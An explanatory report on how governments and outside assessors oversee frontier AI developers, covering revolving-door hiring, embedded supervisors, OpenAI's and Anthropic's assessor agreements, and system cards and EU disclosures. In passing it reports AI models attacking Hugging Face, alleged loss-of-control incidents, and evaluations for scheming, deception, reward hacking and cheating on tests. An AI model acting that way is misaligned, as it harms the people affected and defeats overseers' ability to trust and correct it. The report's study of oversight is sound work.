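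Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic in August as its first head of global affairs. He had worked in President Obama's White House and served on California's Supreme Court, and since January he had sat on the trust that is meant to hold the company to its public mission. Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief* reports that a 2025 study he co-led informed SB 53, a Californian law that Anthropic had endorsed and that now applies to it. A company that hires someone who helped shape a law also gains that person's understanding of what its drafters meant and where they compromised. The report does not suggest that Cuéllar wrote the study with a job in mind.

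Developers also hire from government for reasons that have little to do with lobbying. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that developers have recruited from US intelligence agencies to defend themselves against foreign spies, with OpenAI reportedly hiring from the CIA. Better security at developers also serves the public interest, but the agencies lose some of the few people they had who understand both espionage and AI.

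Developers' staff can also have government experience. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that Logan Graham, the head of the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, had been a special adviser to Boris Johnson when Johnson was prime minister. Graham was one of the staff whom Anthropic reportedly sent to the Commerce Department in June to discuss Fable. His time in government probably helped him explain the model to officials, and it probably also made Anthropic more persuasive.

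The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, sees a pattern in such moves. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026) is the group's list of former officials who have gone into the industry. In *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, Dardari (2026) argues that companies hire them to get what they want, "from lax regulations to lucrative contracts". A list can show that people moved, but it is much harder to show what the companies gained, because that would require finding a decision that went differently because of a job.

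### Does a future job make an official lenient?

Regulatory capture is the tendency of an oversight body to put the interests of the firms it oversees above the public's. Capture can be material, when officials or their bosses stand to gain from favoring the firms. These gains include campaign donations and, for staff hired or seconded from developers, future jobs and pay. Capture can also be cultural, when officials come to see things as the industry does without anyone offering them anything.

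*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines regulatory capture as policy that goes against the public interest because the industry influenced policymakers. This definition excludes bad policies that officials thought up by themselves and good policies that a company successfully argued for. Kelly's move to Anthropic would be part of a case of capture only if it had changed a public decision for the worse.

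The study is based on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of them worked in the United States, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The researchers showed them a list of ways in which companies influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI. The experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10, and information management, in which companies choose what to reveal, in 9. Influence through social or intellectual status and influence through the media each came up in 7.

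The revolving door was not among these six. Some experts said it was already pervasive in Congress, where former staff now lobby on AI, while others did not consider it a major problem yet. One expert recalled a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who took a policy job at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. Another expert expected more such moves once rules took effect, because "whoever wrote the first [AI rules]" would be "highly sought after". The AI Office began enforcing its rules more than two years after the interviews, so this prediction is now easier to test.

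Most of the experts did not believe companies had already captured American AI policy. Those who worried about it mostly expected rules that were too weak, or none at all. These were the opinions of a small group at an early stage, and the researchers did not try to measure whether any official changed a decision. But one former congressional staffer raised a problem that affects even honest hires, saying that offices with more technical expertise are at least sometimes less likely to adopt the most extreme kinds of regulation. As with the workshops on the EU's code, outsiders may not be able to tell whether such an expert has stopped an unworkable rule or one that was merely expensive.

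Researchers have measured the effects of regulators' future jobs more directly in older industries, and the results conflict. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the US financial markets regulator through 284 cases about misleading accounts. Those who later joined private law firms were tougher on average than the others, which is evidence against the idea that lawyers go easy on companies to please future employers. The likely reason is that law firms want to hire lawyers who can win, and lawyers show this by pursuing cases hard. But some groups, such as lawyers based in Washington, showed signs of leniency.

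*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners, by contrast, granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. They were also lenient towards other firms they might have wanted to join. The effect was strongest in years when the firms were hiring, and the patents were of lower quality. Von Knebel also cites a pattern in which commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of the industry in their final year in office.

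The difference may depend on how an official can impress a possible employer. A lawyer shows her skill by being strict, while an examiner can please a firm only by giving it what it asks for. Overseeing frontier AI involves both kinds of work. A government tester who finds a flaw that a developer's own staff missed gives the developer a good reason to hire her. An official who decides whether the flaw should delay the release is in the examiner's position, because a strict decision costs the developer money and shows no particular skill.

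AI also has far fewer employers than law does. An official who delays one developer's model puts a good part of her job prospects at risk, while a lawyer who annoys one firm can still apply to many others. This is a reason to expect stronger pressure in AI than in most of these studies, at least on the people who make the decisions.

A tougher official is not always serving the public. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, found that more people moved between American banking regulators and the private sector, in both directions, when enforcement was intense. This would fit the explanation that stricter and more complicated rules make people who understand them more valuable to banks, and it doesn't look like officials trading leniency for jobs. An AI official could similarly benefit from writing a rule that only she and a few colleagues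 can interpret.

### What the remedies cost

**Cooling-off periods** restrict what officials do after they leave government. Britain can delay a senior official's move to a company, or attach conditions to it, for up to two years. American law mostly restricts contact, so a former senior official may take a job at a developer immediately but may not lobby her old department for a year.

How much knowledge the government loses depends on when the rule applies. A cooling-off period after government service can deter people from joining, though it doesn't directly take knowledge away from the government. Law and Long (2011), in *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners*, found that commissioners in American states with such laws had less expertise and served shorter terms than those elsewhere. They were also less likely to move to private-sector jobs, so the laws seem to have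 worked as intended. von Knebel expects a similar problem in AI, because people may refuse a government job that limits their later careers.

A waiting period before government service would be far worse. An engineer who had spent the year to February 2026 away from AI work to satisfy an ethics rule would have missed the threefold growth in the coding tasks that AI agents could handle, and would have started the government job with knowledge of the previous generation of models.

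**Divestment** means selling or giving up shares. Officials who divest keep their knowledge of the developer's work, but the requirement affects who is willing to take the job. Shares in a private developer are hard to sell at short notice, and employees who leave usually lose any they have not yet earned. US law lets officials defer capital gains tax when they have to sell, which helps someone with listed shares more than someone who has to forfeit hers. Even so, governments should insist on divestment for any official whose decisions affect a developer's value, because an engineer with a large holding could gain or lose more from one decision about the company's next model than she earns from the government in ten years. Governments could make divestment cheaper for recruits by agreeing with developers in advance that employees who leave for an oversight body can sell their shares at the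 next opportunity.

Recusal loses the regulator the most knowledge, because it keeps people off the questions they know best. A developer's employee on a two-year secondment who must avoid her company's business for a year is fully useful for only half her posting. Because the field has only a few leading developers, she also misses a large part of the work during that year. If she will return to the company afterwards, a year's recusal is too short, and she should not take decisions about the company at any point in her posting.

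A narrower recusal would preserve more of the former employee's expertise. She could explain to colleagues how such tests generally work and suggest questions for her old company, but someone else would judge the answers and make the decision. Her explanation would go into the file, where a colleague who had worked at a different developer could challenge it. The British institute, which has recruited from both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, could do this more easily than an office with a single former insider.

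von Knebel warns that borrowing experts can make a regulator more dependent if it doesn't keep what they bring. A secondee should therefore run evaluations alongside permanent staff from the first week. By the time she leaves, one of them should be able to run the next evaluation without her, and if nobody can, the agency will have to ask the developer for another secondee.

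## Placing overseers inside the company

An oversight body can also send its own people into a developer to watch the work without doing any of it. What these overseers learn depends on whether they receive information continuously or only at intervals, and on whether they follow one company or many. Both factors probably matter more than whether they have a desk in the company's office.

Each of these features can exist without the others. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers, receives reports of every trade in US securities and uses software to search them for signs of manipulation. It gets information continuously, but nobody there has to know any one broker well. Britain's bank supervisors have staff who follow a single large bank all year, mostly from the regulator's offices.

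Three outside researchers had on-site access but little time when they investigated OpenAI after its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three, two of them from METR, at first had two days on site and eventually got six. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

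### Reactors and banks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission combines all three features. It has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two per site. Federal regulations require the plant's owner to give them free office space and "immediate unfettered access", the same as regular employees have. Plant staff may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

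A resident inspector typically starts in the control room, reading the operators' logs and asking about anything odd. She attends the morning meeting where managers decide what to repair first, and reads the problem reports workers have filed since the day before. Then she walks through the plant and watches some maintenance. She has to be there because much of the evidence is physical, such as a puddle under a pump or a valve in the wrong position.

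An inspector who is on site every day may still not recognise what she sees. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the pressurised water. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission should have found the corrosion but had relied on inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant. Inspectors had known that acid was leaking but had not realised how serious it was.

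The Federal Reserve relies more on dedicated staff. In 2014 it had a team of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest and most important American banking groups, or 120 to 160 people in all. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (2015), by Thomas Eisenbach and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes the work. Some team members follow one line of business, such as trading, while others follow one kind of risk across the whole bank. They spend most of their time reading the daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports that the bank sends them. They also meet regularly with people at every level of the bank, from directors to specialists.

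### A supervisor's week

Suppose one member of such a team follows a bank's trading business. On Monday she reads the daily risk reports and sees that one group of traders has exceeded its limit for the third time in a month. The reports are accurate, and the traders broke no rule because a manager approved it each time. On Tuesday she has her usual meeting with the manager and asks about the approvals. Eisenbach and colleagues give an example of how supervisors phrase such a question: "How did you get comfortable with that decision?"

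On Wednesday she talks to a colleague who covers the same business at another bank, and learns that three breaches would have gone to a committee there. On Thursday she sits in on the risk committee at the bank she covers. The members praise the traders' profits, and nobody mentions the limit. By Friday the team has to decide whether to ask for the approval records, speak to someone more senior or plan a full examination.

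She could have learned about the three breaches from the reports, but not that the committee ignored them, because its minutes cover only what members discuss. She also knew whom to ask, and could tell from earlier meetings whether the manager was being unusually vague. An official who visited once a year would have had to learn all of that first.

Bank supervisors mostly check whether a bank has a sound process for managing its own risks, rather than redoing its work. They investigate a question themselves when it is important or when they doubt what they have heard. Similarly, a supervisor at an AI developer would ask how the company decides that a test environment is secure, and would only occasionally repeat an evaluation.

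She might start her week there by reviewing alerts from the software that monitors the company's internal agents, and later attend the meeting where staff decide whether a model is ready to release. She could do most of this remotely. She would need to be in the building to examine a model that is too sensitive to leave it, and to watch a tester work, since people learn some things only by watching someone else make repeated attempts, as the Glasgow physicists found with sapphire.

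### Wills's case for supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Wills argues that governments should oversee these companies roughly as they oversee banks. Supervision means oversight with continuing access to a firm's private information and discretion to act on it. Officials need both to make informed decisions and carry them out.

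Wills starts by arguing that AI changes so fast that detailed rules go out of date. This is hard to dispute when the length of coding task that AI agents could handle tripled in a year. But a government could also respond by writing broader rules or revising them more often, so the speed of change doesn't by itself justify supervision.

He then points out that developers know far more than officials, and governments already use supervision in other fields where this is true, including aviation, nuclear power, and food and drug safety. The comparison is imperfect because those fields have more settled ways of measuring danger. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance that a reactor core will be damaged, but there is no agreed equivalent for a frontier model. Wills thinks this uncertainty favours supervision because officials can build expertise as they go. It also makes their judgements harder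 to challenge, because a company can't easily show that a supervisor has misjudged the risk when there is no accepted way to measure it.

Wills's strongest point is that many of the most serious risks are still speculative. A government that bans something because of such a risk may lose the benefits without preventing any harm, but it may act too late if it waits for proof. Supervisors can watch for evidence and offer informal guidance before they order anything.

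Wills also argues that supervisors would learn about models that a company uses only internally and new abilities that it has not announced. This would avoid the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, in which officials need information to start the oversight that would produce it, because supervisors can ask what the company's researchers are currently running without first suspecting a problem.

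Wills would have the legislature prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepts supervision. The developer would send regular reports, and supervisors could ask for more, read internal documents, interview employees at all levels and observe meetings. At first, supervisors might just spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

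Critics worry most about the supervisors' discretion. Wills concedes that supervisors might make arbitrary or biased decisions, obstruct useful innovations or leave companies unsure how to comply. The American restrictions on Fable 5 illustrate the danger, since officials acted within days and never published their letter. Supervisors inside Anthropic could have told the officials how serious the jailbreak was, but that would not have made the officials explain their decision. A law that creates supervisors should therefore require written reasons and allow an appeal, even if some of the reasons have to stay secret.

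**Security** is a more awkward problem because the risk grows with the supervisors' access. Wills warns that supervisors could become a target for hackers. An office that held technical details from five developers would be worth more to a spy than any one developer. Supervisors can reduce the risk by reading sensitive material on the company's own computers and taking away only their conclusions. This is a better reason to place supervisors at a developer than any improvement in their conversations with its staff.

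**Cost** depends on the number of companies. A government that placed teams the size of the Federal Reserve's at five developers would need 75 to 100 people, nearly as many as the British institute's whole technical staff. At $200,000 each, even 75 supervisors would cost $15 million a year, the higher estimate of the American centre's entire budget. Developers could pay through a fee, as large American banks do. But if more companies build models capable enough to be dangerous, the government will have to reserve full teams for the few most capable developers and watch the others less closely.

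Wills's case also depends on whether governments can recruit the right people. He hopes that the authority to make decisions will attract some who could earn more elsewhere. Collin Burns had that authority at the American centre but held his job for less than a week. A politically independent supervisor might be better at keeping staff.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Frontier AI's closest equivalent to resident inspectors is private organisations that work at a developer's invitation. Their embedded assessors work inside the developer for a period, with some of the access its employees have. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring in assessors with employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that ten days later OpenAI published four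 areas and seven principles for this work, including time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research and METR had worked with OpenAI before. Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory that builds tools for examining AI behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. None of the four is part of a government or can compel OpenAI to do anything.

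OpenAI offered assessors access to source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with researchers, and copies of models saved partway through training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It tailored the access to each assessor, so the terms vary a good deal.

| Assessor | What it examines | Duration | Access to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with six people | Staff whom OpenAI approves |
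| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Tied to that run | Under arrangements agreed with OpenAI |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Researchers whom OpenAI approves |
| Goodfire | The inside of models during training | A continuing collaboration | Works with OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it practise tasks and rewarding it for doing them well. METR will choose its own priorities within the selected run. It may also assess the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, but it and OpenAI have not yet agreed on the scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will work on site and examine how well the company's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The two organisations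 intend to follow this with about eight more weeks in early 2027, with broader access.

Goodfire's role is the least like an overseer's. The AI newsletter thezvi notes that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and compares the arrangement to contract work. Goodfire will still publish some of what it learns.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed, and they restrict its conversations with staff. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at the company approaches an assessor, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An engineer therefore can't raise a concern about her own team with Apollo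 privately, whereas at a nuclear plant she could take it straight to the resident inspector.

Apollo will publish two reports, and thezvi quotes its terms for them. Apollo cannot publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. The rule is reasonable because one engineer's remark over lunch may be wrong. But it works badly for the things most worth hearing from engineers, such as that a test result looked too good or that a colleague was uneasy. These are hard to prove, and a company has little reason to confirm them. Apollo can still use such remarks to decide where to look.

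OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for removals just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect what they can judge. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders know least about.

The public descriptions of the agreements mostly cover publication. Boise State Public Radio mentions no right for assessors to share unredacted findings with a government. Without that right, officials would read the same edited reports as everyone else and would have to ask OpenAI for the rest. OpenAI could easily fix this by letting assessors brief a named oversight body in confidence. METR could then tell the AI Office or the British institute what it had to leave out of its published report, and officials could follow up.

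### Is this employee-level access?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk meaningfully with employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help assessors find their blind spots. According to Mother Jones, METR had argued in October that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and computing systems comparable to an employee's when studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

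thezvi raises a different complaint, that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A bank supervisor spends much of her time on exactly that. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI that same week and alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", as ITPro reports. METR had wanted to analyse internal incidents, but an assessment of a single training run will not tell anyone how the company handled the other 79.

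OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

The lack of standards is a good reason to begin with a pilot, but a weaker reason for the list of approved contacts, because there were no standards when Altman made his promise either. The technical access goes well beyond what most outside testers get. thezvi welcomes the agreements as a first step but concludes that they do not meet the September pledge, which seems right.

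### The October dismissals

The list of approved contacts looked worse because OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety a month earlier, in October. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (CNBC, 2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

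Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed his description and said it was committed to embedding assessors and was about to finalise the contracts. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

Both accounts of the dismissals could be true, because an employee can break a company's rules on confidential information by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needs to know. Outsiders can't judge whether the three employees went too far without seeing what they shared and what the rules said. Other employees can't see that evidence either, so they will probably be more careful with assessors whether or not the dismissals were justified. A developer that wants embedded assessors to learn from its staff should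 tell employees in writing what they may discuss with assessors, and promise not to punish honest mistakes.

### Anthropic and the question of who pays

Anthropic acted first, announcing in mid-September that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes this as the field's first embedded partnership and reports that the evaluators will have employee-like access. By that account, Anthropic has come closer to fulfilling the September pledge than OpenAI has.

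Anthropic's choice of assessor is easier to criticise, because it pays Accenture directly for the work, and Accenture also has a deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. A harsh report could therefore cost Accenture more than the assessment fee. CNBC reports that Anthropic acknowledged there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic was also in talks with METR and other nonprofits that would use their own money to try out parts of embedded evaluation.

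Assessors who refuse payment still depend on developers for access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, disclosed that OpenAI gave it four business days with a new model after agreeing to five. According to the standard SecureBio follows, evaluators often need at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this.

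The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would have the government license private assessors. In September, California's governor signed two laws that set up a framework for licensed assessors and a register of AI auditors. A licence could protect an assessor who delivers bad news, but it would not by itself teach officials much. If only the assessors talk to engineers, they will acquire the working knowledge, and officials will again depend on reports.

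### Adopting the firm's outlook

Government supervisors would not need the company's permission to stay, but the longer they stayed, the more they would risk cultural capture, in which overseers adopt the firm's outlook. This is hard to prevent because people absorb that outlook in the same way they gain interactional expertise. Over months of conversation, a supervisor learns which alerts engineers ignore and which risks they consider silly. She needs this knowledge to ask good questions, but she may also start ignoring the same alerts.

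The best-known evidence comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. After the financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more. Beim and his team interviewed about two dozen people, mostly at the New York Fed. His 2009 report described a culture in which staff deferred to the banks they supervised and sought agreement among themselves until their warnings had lost much of their force. One person told him that capture had been visible within three weeks. Beim recommended that the New York Fed hire and tolerate people who would speak up.

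Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 and worked in its team at Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published parts of the recordings in 2014. In one, her superior described a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander as "legal but shady". When the team discussed how to raise its concerns, a colleague worried about putting Goldman on the defensive.

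Segarra had concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said that her superiors pressed her to change this finding and that the New York Fed fired her in May 2012 because she refused. The New York Fed rejected her allegations, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whose account was right. Because she chose what to record and was in a dispute with her employer, the recordings are weak evidence of why she lost her job. They are better evidence of how supervisors talked when they thought no outsider was listening, and they fit what Beim had heard two years earlier from people who had no lawsuit.

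The assessors at OpenAI will hardly be there long enough for this to happen, but some may already share the developers' outlook when they arrive. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it works in a shared research centre alongside some AI company staff, and that people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which help against financial interests but do much less about friendship or about having learned the subject from the same people.

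### Rotation, second teams and headquarters

Regulators usually rotate overseers before they grow too comfortable with the company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has limited resident inspectors to seven years at one plant, and bank supervisors commonly move after three to five. A new supervisor asks about things her predecessor had stopped noticing, but she lacks most of the knowledge of the company that made her predecessor useful.

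JPMorgan's losses in 2012 show how expensive this can be. The bank lost about $6 billion on trades by its Chief Investment Office, most of them made in London. The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in 2014 that New York Fed supervisors had identified risks in that office years earlier and planned to examine it, but never did. A reorganisation in 2011 replaced much of the supervisory team, and the New York Fed lost a good deal of what it knew about the office. An examination might have missed the problem anyway, and the reorganisation was not a planned rotation, but a rotation that moves many people at once would cause the same loss of knowledge.

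Shorter postings leave a team with fewer experienced people. Suppose that a team has 16 people, that they leave at evenly spaced times, and that each needs a year to learn how a company works. With a four-year limit on postings, four people leave each year and 12 of the 16 are past their first year at any time. With a two-year limit, eight leave each year and only eight are past their first year, a third fewer than under the four-year limit.

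Rotation should be somewhat less disruptive at an AI developer than at a bank, because much of what a departing supervisor knows about particular models would soon be out of date anyway. Her successor would mainly have to learn who makes decisions, whom to trust and what the company's staff mean by their words, and could learn some of this by working alongside her for a few months. If the departing supervisor then moves to another developer, she can compare the two, though she must not share one company's secrets with the other.

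A second team can challenge the supervisors placed inside a company without replacing them. For its stress tests, which estimate how each large bank would fare in the same hypothetical recession, the Federal Reserve uses specialists who compare all the banks and have no relationship with any one of them to protect. At AI developers, a second team could take one evaluation a year from each company's supervisors and judge the result independently. Comparing the results would show whether the supervisors at one developer always accept lower standards than the others do.

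Review from headquarters takes some decisions away from the supervisors who work with the company every day. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve gave a committee run from Washington more control over how it supervised the largest banks. A supervisor can deliver bad news more easily when she can blame the committee. But the committee knows only what the on-site team reports, so it can't correct a team that has stopped noticing a problem. It could also weaken a warning further if all its members have to agree on the wording. Beim found that this need for agreement was part of the problem at the New York Fed.

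A sensible starting point for frontier AI would be to post overseers for about four years, stagger their departures, and have a second team do a yearly check. Headquarters should see any disagreement between the two teams in its original form, including the name of anyone who wanted to go further.

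## What written disclosures contain

Few oversight bodies have anyone inside a developer, so officials learn most of what they know about a particular model from written disclosures. Some of these are public documents, some are confidential filings that a law or a code the company has signed requires it to send to a government body, and some are answers to questions that a regulator thought to ask.

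| Disclosure | Who chooses the content | Who checks it | What a false statement can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public document | The developer, above any legal minimum | Researchers, journalists and rivals, mostly without the evidence | Reputation, and in California up to $1 million per violation |
| Confidential filing | A law or code sets the headings, and the developer fills them in | The regulator's staff, if they have time | The same in California, or a larger fine if it breaches the EU's AI Act |
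| Answer to a formal EU request | The regulator chooses the questions | The regulator's staff, who can ask again or test the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European fine applies even if the company was only negligent, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million for one misleading answer in the EU. California's SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The same company would owe at most $1 million per violation there, and nothing if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Both penalties can deter a company only if it thinks a false statement might be discovered.

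### What developers publish

A developer publishes a system card with a new model. The card reports how staff tested the model, what they found and which safeguards they added, and it can run to more than 200 pages. A safety framework covers all the developer's models and sets out which dangerous abilities the developer looks for and what it will do if it finds one.

Developers began publishing these disclosures voluntarily, but SB 53 now sets a minimum. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish its intended uses, any restrictions on them, and basic facts such as the languages it supports. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They can put all of this in a system card.

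The same large developers must publish a safety framework and review it every year. They have 30 days to publish a new version after making a material change, as Kwon and Casper explain. They can remove trade secrets and security details from the published version, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

In the EU, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary must cover public and private datasets, data scraped from websites, user data and synthetic (computer-generated) data, and describe how the provider respected copyright and removed illegal content. These summaries are mostly for authors and publishers checking whether a company used their work, and they are of little help to an official who wants to know what a model can do.

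### How much the public documents say

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who makes the decisions. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%.

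Vague wording was a major reason for the low scores. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, and it is often unclear who would have the final say. No company scored 25% or more for defining how much risk it would accept. An official who reads one of these frameworks therefore can't predict what the company would do after an alarming test result, and would struggle to show later that it had broken a commitment. Stelling and colleagues add that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so they could all lower their standards together.

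The researchers who scored the frameworks work at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and took their criteria from an earlier paper that three of them co-wrote, so they were partly grading companies against their own proposal. They recorded whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was. A company may also do more or less than it writes down.

A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 54%, three times the median, without inventing anything. The gap is widest for governance, where that company would score 75% and the median is 20%. Seven of the twelve scored nothing for internal audit, which banks have had for decades, so companies can't blame that omission on how new the science is.

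The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how many facts companies disclose about their main models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 indicators, covering how it built the model, the model itself, and what happens after release. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and how people use their models.

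Some of the fall is probably due to the researchers replacing many of the index's indicators and adding companies that had never taken part. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business. But IBM doesn't compete to build the most capable models, so it has less to lose by describing its methods.

### One claim in a system card

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is one of the more detailed disclosures. Anthropic had promised stronger precautions if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, so it had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could. It concluded that the model could not. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's automated tests, so they could no longer rule the ability out, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. None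 of the 16 people surveyed believed that better tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months.

Anthropic openly says in the card that the tests had stopped being useful and that its conclusion rests on the opinions of 16 people. It also discloses that it went back to some respondents whose answers seemed inconsistent. It says they had either been thinking of a different threshold or thought less of the model on reflection.

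Readers have to take Anthropic's word that these 16 people were fairly chosen and felt free to give an unwelcome answer. They worked for the company, and a "yes" could have made the release more expensive. Readers also have to trust that those who changed their answers did so because they had misunderstood the question, not because their employer had asked again.

An official who knows how such surveys go wrong would want to ask:

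- Did you also go back to anyone who had answered no? If Anthropic rechecked only the surprising answers, the result would tend to move towards zero.
- How many people would have had to say yes before you took the stronger precautions?
- Whom did you leave out, and did any of them disagree?
- What was the last piece of research you gave the model that it couldn't finish, and where did it go wrong?
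- Would you give the same answer today?

The people who wrote the card could answer the first three questions, and could have included the answers in a longer card. Only the people surveyed can answer the other two. No one can answer the last one from the card, because it describes what those surveyed thought in February.

### What developers file in confidence

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to keep a completed Model Documentation Form for each general-purpose model and to send the AI Office what it asks for from the form. The required fields include:

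- the model's name, release date and dependence on earlier models
- its architecture, its number of adjustable values, and the kinds of input and output it handles
- how the company distributes it, under what licence and for what uses
- the main steps in training and the reasons for important design choices
- the type, source, amount and selection of the training data
- the computing power, time and energy that training took, and how the company measured them

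Most of these fields have definite answers. An official who has never run an evaluation could spot a blank field, and a specialist could check whether the reported computing power fits the size of the model and its data. The form helps officials decide which rules apply to a model but gives them almost no information about whether the model is dangerous.

Providers of the most capable models also write a Safety and Security Model Report. Each report describes the model and its intended behavior, the risks staff identified, how they tested for those risks and which safeguards they chose. The company must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It must also include any reports by outside evaluators, or explain why there are none. The company normally sends the report to the AI Office by the day the model goes on the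 market, but if it is acting in good faith, it can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to send the full report.

The samples may be the most useful field for someone with working knowledge. For each relevant evaluation, the company must supply at least five randomly chosen examples of what the model received and what it did. An official can read these to see whether the model stopped early, misused a tool or cheated.

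If a model cheats in one run out of 20, five random samples have only about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95^5) of including a run in which it cheats. Fifty samples have about a 92% chance. The Code lets the AI Office ask for more samples, and it should do so for any evaluation that matters to its decision.

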